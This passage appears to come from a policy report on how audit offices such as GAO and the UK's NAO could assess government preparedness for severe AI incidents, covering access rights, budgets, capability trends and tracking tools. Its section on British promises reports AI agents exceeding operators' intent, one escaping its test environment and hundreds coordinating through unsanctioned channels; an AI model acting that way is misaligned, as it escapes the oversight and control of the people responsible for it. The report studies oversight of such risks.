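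The President or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit by certifying that the record belongs to certain categories exempt from public release, such as internal deliberations or law enforcement files, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations. They cannot delegate this decision and must give Congress a full explanation. An incident log that contained legal advice or details of a criminal investigation might well qualify.

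GAO's position is weakest with intelligence agencies. It can request records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but it cannot sue to obtain them. Since 2011 the agencies have been under a directive from the Director of National Intelligence to cooperate with GAO in general, but usually to withhold information from reviews of their core work, such as collecting and analysing intelligence.

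If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign state was preparing AI agents to attack the power grid, GAO could not force the agency to reveal what it knew or when it found out. GAO could ask the Department of Energy when it received a warning and what officials did next. But if the intelligence agency never passed on a warning, GAO might not learn that the agency had known about the threat.

### The British bar on questioning policy

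The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, a right to see documents that a department holds or controls if an audit reasonably requires them. The people who hold the documents must also explain them. The NAO chooses its own subjects, but it must take account of proposals from the Public Accounts Committee.

The Act lets the NAO examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but not question the merits of the department's policy objectives. For example, if ministers approved an AI incident plan under which hospitals should regain their main network within three days of an attack, the NAO could not question the merits of that objective.

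| Question | Can the NAO examine it? |
|---|---|
| Have departments carried out the AI incident plan? | Yes |
| Could hospitals recover within three days? | Yes |
| Did officials give ministers sound figures on costs and risks? | Yes |
| Should ministers have aimed for one day? | No |
| Should the government halt the development of advanced AI? | No |
| If Parliament ordered a halt, did the responsible department enforce it? | Yes |

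It can be hard to tell whether a gap in a plan is an oversight or a policy decision. If the plan ignores loss of control, officials may have forgotten about it, or ministers may have decided that it was too unlikely to justify the cost. The auditor can criticise an oversight. If ministers made a decision, the auditor can describe what the plan leaves out and check whether they had good evidence, but cannot overrule them. If ministers have never decided how much risk to accept, as the NAO found for pandemics, the auditor can report that too, without proposing a level.

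The bar leaves political choices to people voters can remove, and it probably makes departments more willing to open their files. But it also means that a department could get a good report for perfectly carrying out a very unambitious plan, so readers should check what the plan was supposed to achieve.

GAO's law contains no equivalent bar, and GAO often suggests that Congress change a law. But whether to halt AI development depends on how people weigh its risks against its benefits, so GAO would probably set out the options, as it did in its technology assessments.

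### Secret evidence and restricted reports

Auditors with the right security clearance can read classified documents but cannot publish their contents. GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff. Under the U.S. Code, these rules do not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress.

When an audit includes secret material, GAO gives the draft to the agency for a security review. It then sends a restricted report to the legislators and staff who are allowed to see it, and often publishes a second version without the sensitive parts. The Yellow Book requires auditors to disclose that they have left something out and why.

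A legislator who reads the restricted report can question officials in a closed hearing, change the agency's budget or propose a law, but cannot tell voters what is wrong. The press cannot report the findings, and outside experts cannot check the auditors' reasoning. Public report cards helped get senior managers' attention before Y2K, and most of that pressure is lost when a report is secret. An agency might also be tempted to classify a finding because it is embarrassing.

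Some findings should stay secret. A list of the power companies that could not detect an AI-run attack would help an attacker. Auditors can publish how many weaknesses they found and how many the agency has fixed, without saying where those weaknesses are. GAO took a similar approach with the 17 infrastructure risk assessments.

The British system has similar gaps. The NAO audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, but the government publishes only a short combined statement. The NAO's published audit of government cyber security excluded systems classified secret or above, so readers cannot tell whether those systems are better or worse protected than the rest.

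### What auditors can get from AI companies

Neither GAO nor the NAO has general authority over private companies. GAO can issue subpoenas to people outside the government, but only for records it already has a right to see by law or by that person's agreement. It could not demand an AI developer's safety tests merely because Congress was worried about them.

Government contracts give auditors some access to companies' records. US procurement law lets GAO examine a contractor's records if they relate directly to certain kinds of government contract, and the NAO can see some documents held by British government contractors. If a company sold a chatbot to an agency, GAO could probably examine its records of that sale, but probably not tests the company ran on an unreleased model for its own purposes.

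An agency can also negotiate for prompt notice of incidents and permission to run its own tests. But this works only with companies that want the government's business. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may have no contract with any agency.

**Congress can also grant access for a particular task.** The CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law, required GAO to monitor the government's response and report every other month for most of the first year. Under the U.S. Code, GAO could see the relevant records of federal, state and local agencies, contractors and anyone who received the money. A law on AI emergencies could include a similar clause covering developers, although they would probably resist it more strongly than organisations that had accepted public money.

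Government testers may be the most promising source of information for auditors. The UK minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models. AISI is part of the government, so the NAO could ask to see its test results, its agreements with developers and what it told ministers. GAO could make similar requests to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Auditors would not need to test the models themselves, but they would see only what developers had agreed to share with the testers.

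AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly would not give AISI their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI published test results for two OpenAI models in December, so it had not lost access to the company's models for good. But it still depends on companies' goodwill, so it cannot promise ministers or an auditor that it will see the next model.

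### The Commons committee's findings

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but noted that AISI is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. They found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

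The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The power to obtain models would not by itself allow AISI to verify every safety claim. Suppose a company says that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and that its staff never let the model run unsupervised. AISI could test the refusal rate with access to the model, but checking the claim about supervision would require the company's internal logs or permission to visit.

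Other gaps on the list would matter in an emergency. The committee found that companies have no duty to report incidents, that the government cannot order a company to restrict or halt the release of a model, and that whistleblowers have too little protection. It also wanted stronger controls on how companies use and contain models before release.

Legal powers would also have limits. Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might decide not to sell it there. British users could also download some Chinese models whatever the law required. Partly for these reasons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended international cooperation as well as new laws.

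The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, asked for such powers before the committee did. In July it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

MPs can recommend new powers, but the NAO must not comment on the merits of policy. If Parliament created the powers, the NAO could audit how officials used them. A duty to report incidents would also produce records that an auditor could use to check how quickly officials had responded to each incident. Without new laws, the NAO could still report how many of the year's frontier models AISI had tested before release.

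*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, written on 30 November by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), said that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles that day. This was the chair's interpretation, not a formal government reply. In the same discussion, the Prime Minister quoted a letter from AISI, received the day before, warning that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. A future auditor could ask what the government did after receiving the letter.

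### The dismissal of inspectors general

A legal right to records is of limited use to an auditor who can be fired for using it. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two of the cabinet departments that had one, according to The Independent. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

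A president may dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to that person. Eight dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025, including those for the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found that the President had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. According to CBS News, she noted that the President could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

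Judge Reyes postponed the remaining questions until the Supreme Court had ruled on *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the Court ruled in the President's favour (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal.

It does not obviously settle the inspectors general's case. Congress had never barred presidents from dismissing inspectors general without good cause, and only required notice and reasons. A court might see those requirements as a reasonable way to keep Congress informed, or as another limit on the President's authority. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

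A serious argument for giving presidents more control over federal agencies is that voters then know whom to blame. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, agrees that accountability has eroded but argues that the Supreme Court's approach weakens expert agencies just as pandemics, climate change and advanced AI make them more necessary. The argument for control also seems weaker for watchdogs than for other officials, because voters can't blame a president for a bad emergency plan if nobody tells them it is bad.

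The offices kept publishing reports after the dismissals. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs was among those dismissed, and a year later that office published its warning about chatbots in patient care. It is much harder to know whether any office has avoided a subject that might anger the White House, because there is no report to examine if an office never starts an audit.

### GAO's leadership and budget

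GAO is part of the legislative branch, so its head, the Comptroller General, is better protected from removal. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or joint resolution. In Britain, the head of the NAO serves a single 10-year term and can lose the post only if both Houses of Parliament request it.

The President nominates the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head. Brown was still acting head in April 2026, when GAO presented its budget request to a Senate committee. An acting head might hesitate to start long or controversial work that a successor could cancel, although GAO published its covert tests of AI platforms and its critical audit of the Pentagon in 2026.

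The figures below come from Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | $811.9 million | $811.9 million | $860.1 million |
| Other funds | $111.7 million | $91.4 million | $50.3 million |
| Total | $923.6 million | $903.3 million | $910.3 million |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 3,556 | 3,353 | 3,210 |

GAO asked Congress for 5.9% more in 2027, but its total budget would rise by less than 1%, because most of the increase would replace other funds that are running out. Even if Congress granted the full request, GAO would have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

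In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's congressional funding roughly in half, to about $415 million, but Congress kept the funding at its existing level.

Congressional requests and legal mandates take up at least 95% of GAO's resources, leaving no more than about $45 million a year for work that GAO chooses itself, across all subjects. Whether GAO examines preparedness for AI harm therefore depends mainly on what Congress asks for. Representative August Pfluger has requested a review of how hostile groups use AI as a weapon, according to Nextgov, and House Democrats want GAO to find out which capabilities CISA lost when its staff shrank by about a third.

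A letter from members of Congress is a weaker way to request a GAO audit than a mandate. Brown told the Senate that mandates are GAO's highest priority, and the U.S. Code requires GAO to investigate when either House, or a committee responsible for revenue or spending, orders it to. If members wanted an audit of preparedness for catastrophic AI scenarios, they would do best to require it by law, with a clause on access to developers.

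GAO has also been in conflict with OMB, largely over money that Congress has approved and the administration has not spent. GAO ruled in several cases in 2025 that the administration had withheld such money unlawfully, and OMB rejected that view. In early 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, criticised GAO again in new guidance, according to Nextgov. GAO has continued to publish unwelcome findings, including that the Department of Government Efficiency had claimed savings that never happened.

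The conflict between OMB and GAO matters for audits of AI because OMB writes the rules on how federal agencies use AI, and its director is one of the two people who can block a GAO lawsuit over records. If OMB regards GAO as an opponent, it may answer only the questions the law requires it to.

### The case against GAO

Some of GAO's critics want it to be more aggressive, rather than wanting to escape its scrutiny. In *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, Lips (2026) argues that GAO has drifted and that Congress should push it harder.

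GAO credits its annual reporting on duplicated government programmes with about $725 billion in financial benefits since 2011. Yet according to former staff of Senator Tom Coburn, GAO had declined to do this work until Coburn had it written into law. If that account is right, GAO can badly misjudge what deserves attention, and Congress should not assume that it will start an audit of AI emergencies unprompted.

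Lips also points out that more than 5,300 GAO recommendations remain open, many for over a decade, and that GAO has removed a public file listing them all. In 2024 a House committee called for a trial of deadlines for new recommendations, but 20 months later there was no sign of a trial. Agencies may be ignoring good advice, or some of the advice may not have been worth following, and outsiders can't easily tell which without the full list. GAO's inspector general has also criticised the agency for leaving some data out of its figures on hiring times, according to Nextgov.

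Another complaint is that GAO saves less money than it used to. The ten-year average is $116 in savings for every dollar from Congress, and Lips reports that recent results have been lower. GAO's figures for 2025 support this, since $62.7 billion in financial benefits is about $77 per dollar. Lips also wants GAO to publish its estimates in full so that others, such as the Congressional Budget Office, can check them. This is reasonable, since GAO expects the agencies it audits to show their evidence.

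Savings per dollar would be a poor measure of work on preparedness, because its main benefit is preventing harm. An office under pressure to raise its average savings would gain more by looking for mistaken benefit payments, which are easier to count.

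## Speed, staff skills and tracking over time

An audit office that gets every record it asks for may still publish too late to be useful. Many audits take a year or more, and AI models keep improving in the meantime.

### How old the evidence is

The European parallel audit took 22 months from its first meeting to publication. According to EUROSAI, the audit offices began choosing topics in May 2024 and started the audit work that July. The first findings came in late 2024 and the last in October 2025. The coordinators sent round a full draft in January 2026 and published the report in March, when its findings were about five to 15 months old.

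GAO's October 2026 report on the Pentagon used staffing figures from February 2026 and a survey that the department's components had answered between June and August 2025.

Some of this delay is useful, because an agency that sees a draft can correct mistakes, and a security review can stop an auditor from publishing something an attacker could use.

AI capabilities can change a great deal in eight months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimated that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

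growth in task length = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Eight months is about 2.2 doublings, or a factor of nearly five. The table applies the same formula to evidence from several of the audits described earlier.

| Evidence | Age at publication | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| White House guidance in GAO's privacy audit | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Last answers in the European parallel audit | 5 months | 2.6 times |
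| Staffing figures in the Pentagon audit | 8 months | 4.7 times |
| Risk assessments in GAO's infrastructure audit | 11 months | 8 times |
| Last survey answers in the Pentagon audit | 14 months | 15 times |
| First findings in the European parallel audit | 15 months | 18 times |

The older rows probably overstate the change, because progress seems to have been slower before 2026. METR put the task length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, a rise of up to about 27-fold. A steady doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a 47-fold rise over those 20 months. This comparison is rough, because METR used newer and harder tasks for the later figure.

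### What METR measures

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and times them. It runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a 27-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for 27 hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

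Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. A fivefold rise in the length of tasks AI can complete therefore does not make it five times as capable, let alone five times as dangerous.

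The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the horizons would grow by a factor of about 4 to 5.5 over eight months. The blogger could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

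A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

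METR accepts part of this argument, since its own research found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam's figures are probably more useful for an auditor estimating how soon AI could take over a department's casework. METR's tasks more closely resemble the work involved in cyberattacks, where AISI's tests also found very rapid progress in 2026. But neither METR's estimate nor AISI's results measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

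### Which findings go out of date

Findings about staffing stay useful for a fairly long time. A reader in October could find out with one phone call whether the Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled the vacancies that Oliverio reported. It would be just as easy to check whether a missing charter had been written, or whether a contract still gave an agency no right to test its software. Political changes can still make such findings outdated, as happened when the Pentagon redefined Responsible AI halfway through GAO's audit.

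A finding that a network could withstand AI attackers may be wrong within months. Auditors who report such a finding should give the date of the test and the AI models used, so that readers know which attackers the network withstood.

Emergency plans are harder to classify, because a plan can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. Suppose the invented benefits agency plans for its security staff to read overnight alerts at eight each morning. This may be good enough if attackers need several days to get from a stolen password to the payment records. If an AI agent can do it in three hours, the staff will arrive too late. If an auditor had recorded the attack speed the plan was based on, the agency could easily see when new test results showed that attacks could be faster.

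Auditors do not have to run those tests themselves. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, which is very quick by audit standards, but it does not measure every important model. Audit offices also have faster ways to reach legislators than a full report. Brown told the Senate that in fiscal year 2025 GAO testified 46 times and gave members of Congress technical help more than 640 times, including briefings on earlier work. Auditors can use a briefing to tell a committee that an old finding has become more serious, but they would need new evidence to show that an agency had fixed the problem.

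### Using AI to audit and auditing AI

Recent evidence on audit offices' AI skills is mostly about using AI to audit, such as summarising 5,000 pages of contracts with a chatbot. There is less about auditing AI, such as checking whether a benefits agency's fraud model wrongly flags young people, which an auditor could do with a spreadsheet. Both tasks require knowing how AI makes mistakes, but training staff to use chatbots will not teach them to design a test of a fraud model.

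Heyaca and Pallotta, in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a paper the OECD published in May 2026, drew on consultations with 15 audit institutions in 14 countries and the European Union. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* gives the main figures, which match these numbers of institutions:

| | Institutions out of 15 |
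|---|---|
| Had a formal AI strategy | 10 (67%) |
| Had internal AI guidelines or policies | 12 (80%) |
| Offered staff training on AI | 13 (87%) |
| Had at least one AI tool in regular use | 13 (87%) |

The tools look for unusual payments, extract data from documents, predict which organisations are likely to get into trouble, and draft or translate text. Many were still small or experimental. Heyaca and Pallotta found that fragmented data and a shortage of in-house technical experts held back wider use.

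A legislature cannot learn from these figures whether any of the 15 could examine a department's AI system. The 15 may also not be typical of audit offices, because they are few and those with AI projects had more to report to the OECD.

**GAO**'s *AI Strategy* (August 2026) has five parts, and GAO rated its own progress on each, using a scale that runs from "foundational" through "developing" to "advanced". It rated governance, choice of AI uses, workforce and monitoring as "developing", and data and infrastructure as "foundational". These ratings are GAO's own judgement for now, but it plans to develop measures for each part before it updates the strategy in 2027.

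Most of the strategy concerns GAO's own use of AI, but the workforce section also covers auditing AI. GAO wants its training to prepare staff to audit agencies' changing uses of AI, including the financial, security and safety implications. Working groups in a staff network set up in 2023 collaborate on such audits. In June 2026, GAO brought back the post of chief technology officer, whose duties include evaluating new technologies.

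GAO expects other agencies to track the costs and results of their AI uses and to decide how much AI risk they will accept, but it has not yet developed processes for the first or done the second itself. It deserves credit for admitting this publicly, and an office that has struggled to write its own AI rules may give agencies more practical advice. But the gaps also mean that GAO has limited experience in judging whether an agency's controls are realistic.

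In its AI strategy, the National Audit Office (NAO, 2026) describes five stages of progress, with separate goals for auditing government AI and for using AI in its own work.

| Stage | Dates | Auditing government AI | The NAO's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Set up in 2025 | Develop methods and skills, find out where government uses AI | Clear rules and low-risk uses |
| Evidenced value | 2026–27 | A few case studies | A few uses with proven benefits |
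| Embedded and scalable | 2027–29 | Consistent methods in priority audits | Shared systems across teams |
| Business as usual | 2030–35 | A routine part of audit work | A routine part of daily work |
| Adaptive and future ready | 2035 onwards | Anticipate and respond to new AI risks | Adapt quickly as AI changes |

The office's timetable looks slow compared with METR's estimate. Even if progress slowed and task length doubled only once a year, AI would be completing tasks eight times as long as it can now by the end of 2029, just before the "business as usual" stage begins. The last stage, when the office expects to be able to anticipate new AI risks, is nine years away.

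That comparison is a little unfair, because the NAO is already testing its methods on current audits and doesn't have to wait until 2030 to audit an AI system. A few good case studies could also be more useful than a routine check in every audit. The NAO's list of planned actions has earlier dates than the table. In 2026–27 a working group will look at how the office should audit bodies that use AI. The office then plans to include AI systems in relevant audits in 2027–28 and to treat AI services as a normal part of its work from 2028–29.

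Both strategies concentrate on the AI that public bodies use, so they are mainly about auditing readiness to use AI. Auditing preparedness for harm from AI would require some of the same technical knowledge, as well as expertise in emergency planning, computer networks and disease control. Audit offices already have some people with this expertise from their work on cyber security and COVID-19. The European project also let participants learn from one another. At one of its ten meetings, for example, a Norwegian auditor presented Norway's audit of government AI.

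AI could speed up preparedness audits, for example by comparing 50 agencies' emergency plans and listing those that never mention a supplier's failure. It would do less to shorten the time an agency takes to hand over its plans or reply to a draft. GAO's strategy also rules out using AI to replace site visits and direct observation. Even an AI review of every document in the benefits agency would not have revealed that the weekend duty officer could not stop the claims system.

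Using commercial models also exposes the audit offices to supplier failures. The NAO is giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot, and GAO's strategy allows for models from outside suppliers. A serious failure at one of those suppliers could leave auditors without their own tools just when Parliament or Congress wanted them to investigate. Auditors, like agency staff, therefore need to be able to work without AI.

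### Following up recommendations

The simplest way to track an agency is to check whether it does what the auditors recommended. GAO publishes each recommendation on its website and marks it as open until the agency has carried it out or GAO decides it no longer applies. In Britain, the government replies formally to the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, and the NAO publishes its own tracker.

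A GAO recommendation on the Pentagon's AI workforce shows how slowly agencies can act on audit recommendations. GAO found that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it, and recommended making someone responsible for completing that work. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to issue new guidance, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open, so in October 2026 it suggested that Congress step in. Without a list of its AI staff, the department would have trouble finding the right experts in an emergency.

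The share of recommendations that agencies carry out depends heavily on the subject and on how long they have had to act. GAO has made more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and agencies had carried out about 84% of them by August 2025, according to Brown. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four (11%) of the 35 AI recommendations from December 2023 described earlier.

The comparison may make agencies look worse on AI than they are. They had about 19 months to act on the AI recommendations, but up to 15 years to act on some of the cyber security ones. GAO normally measures implementation after four years, which will be December 2027 for the 35 AI recommendations. Agencies also disagreed with some of the AI recommendations. OMB, for example, rejected one because it had recently taken action, but GAO kept the recommendation.

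Newer AI recommendations have also been slow to take effect. Homeland Security expects to take 27 months to implement the one on infrastructure risk assessments. A four-year wait is hard to accept for defences against AI models that did not exist when the auditors wrote their report, even if it is normal for a payroll system.

An implementation rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. An agency could reach 90% by updating nine policy documents, even if the tenth recommendation was to give its hospitals a backup network. A legislature would learn more about preparedness from a short list of the most serious open recommendations, with the date of each and the harm that further delay could cause.

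Auditors also need to revisit closed recommendations. An auditor can reasonably close a recommendation to rehearse an incident plan once the agency has done so. If a much more capable model appears a year later, the record will still be accurate, but the rehearsal may no longer be good evidence that the agency could handle an incident.

### The High-Risk List

GAO's High-Risk List, which helped draw attention to Y2K, tracks whole problems over many years. GAO started it in 1990 and updates it every two years, at the start of each Congress. It covers federal programmes and activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major reform. The February 2025 edition has 38 areas.

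To decide whether an area can come off the list, GAO rates it as having met, partly met or not met each of five criteria:

| Criterion | What GAO looks for |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Strong support from senior officials |
| Capacity | Enough people and resources to solve the problem |
| Action plan | A plan that identifies the causes and sets out solutions |
| Monitoring | A way to check whether the solutions are working |
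| Demonstrated progress | Evidence that the problem is getting smaller |

GAO used the same criteria for different areas, so Congress can compare them and see which criterion each has yet to meet. Y2K came off GAO's High-Risk List in 2001, after the date change had passed and computer systems had kept working. Cybersecurity has been on the list since 1997, which shows that listing a problem does not guarantee a solution.

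The 2025 edition has no separate area for AI. AI comes up mainly under cyber security, where one action GAO wants from the government is securing emerging technologies such as AI. This covers part of the danger from AI-run attacks, but no area covers preparedness for AI harm as a whole, and the list does not track loss of control.

The next edition is due in early 2027, but GAO can add an area at any time. In January 2022 it added the Department of Health and Human Services' leadership and coordination of public health emergencies. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI area, because it concerns the government's ability to handle emergencies of several kinds. GAO added it about two years after COVID-19 reached the United States, so an AI area could also come late.

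The first four criteria would suit AI preparedness quite well. An auditor could check whether a senior official was in charge, whether that official had enough staff, and whether there was a plan that someone monitored. The fifth, demonstrated progress, would be much harder to judge. For AI-run cyberattacks, GAO could look at how quickly agencies detected intruders in tests. For loss of control, it could count exercises and agreements with AI companies, but these would be weak evidence of progress.

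### ClimateScanner

The High-Risk List covers one country. In ClimateScanner, an INTOSAI project led by Brazil's supreme audit institution, auditors around the world use the same method to assess their governments' action on climate change. The method takes an office less time than a full audit.

The assessment has three parts. Under governance, auditors look at laws, responsibilities and coordination between public bodies. Under public policies, they look at plans to cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Under finance, they check whether the government can identify and track its spending on climate action. Auditors rate their government on a common scale and enter the results in a shared online tool. The organisers presented the first global results, covering more than 60 countries, at the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024. Other audit offices took part afterwards.

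A similar tool for AI would have advantages over the European parallel audit, which used many yes-or-no questions and covered a small group of countries. A graded scale can separate a country that has drafted an incident plan from one that has also rehearsed it. Auditors would fill in the ratings themselves, so they could ask for documents first.

ClimateScanner has weaknesses that an AI version would share. Each audit office rates its own government, so a strict office and a lenient one could give different ratings to the same arrangements. Offices choose whether to take part, and governments with the worst records may have auditors who lack the money or freedom to do so. The ratings also cover what governments have arranged rather than the results, and a country can have good climate laws while its emissions rise. Researchers can compare the climate ratings with emissions, but an AI version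 would have no similar outcome to check its ratings against.

Offices could reduce the first weakness by having auditors from two other countries check a sample of each office's ratings. This would take time and might be impossible when plans are secret.

Auditors can measure change by asking the same questions in each assessment, but they may miss dangers that appeared after they wrote the list. If they change the questions, a higher score may mean only that the new ones are easier. The offices could keep a core of perhaps ten questions for many years, such as whether hospitals have worked for a day without their network and whether officials can reach every major AI company at night. They could revise the rest each year and report those answers separately from the trend.

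## How an audit of readiness for a severe AI incident could work

An auditor could start by testing a government's readiness for a severe AI incident against the government's own promises. Britain had made few such promises by the start of 2026. In February a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across government for loss of control over AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in writing on 5 March. He described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals, but did not name any coordinating mechanism.

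### What Britain has promised since

The government's position changed after a series of incidents over the summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported AI agents that went beyond what their operators intended. One agent escaped from its test environment, as in the Hugging Face incident. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have. All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced.

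Narayan said that good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those standards would have passed all of the organisations.

The government announced further measures on 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials will also explore how to identify and report near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules should cover loss of control.

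Then, in late November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. His response, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), includes a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and a new cabinet committee on AI.

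The table shows what an auditor could do with the main promises in early December 2026.

| Promise | Date | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents | 7 September | Money spent, staff hired, what the response team can do |
| Work out how to respond to incidents with AI agents | 12 October | Whether the work is progressing |
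| Look at how to identify and report near misses | 12 October | Whether anyone has started |
| Explore covering loss of control in the bill and related rules | 12 October | Which options officials have considered |
| Review every department's cyber defences | 30 November | Whether the review is under way, and later what it found |
| Require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours | 30 November | Nothing until the bill becomes law |

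Several of these are commitments only to consider an issue. The October announcement gave no deadlines for the work on AI agents or near misses, so an auditor could report slow progress but could not say that officials had missed a deadline. An early recommendation to set deadlines would be useful.

The 24-hour rule is much more precise, but it might not apply to an attack like the one on DWP. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should also cover government services.

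Near-miss reporting has been under discussion since at least 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of a system for reporting AI incidents a "concerning gap" in the government's plans. The centre pointed out that authorities in aviation and medicine already collect and investigate incident reports.

### American and Australian criteria

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in October 2026. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. The practices are voluntary, so GAO could use them as criteria for good practice but could not accuse an agency that ignored them of breaking a rule.

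Other American commitments are harder to use as audit criteria. The White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September, and the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). An executive order can give agencies duties that an auditor can check, but a president can revoke it, as happened to the order behind the infrastructure risk assessments. The White House had also been working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Auditors with clearance might be able to read these measures, but INTOSAI's principles call for criteria that are available to a report's readers.

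Australia has already had to respond to a real incident, which involved OpenAI and affected Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that the weaknesses the incident exposed mattered more than the immediate damage. OpenAI's first disclosure to the agency was inadequate in both timing and method. The government's well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider the wider consequences early enough.

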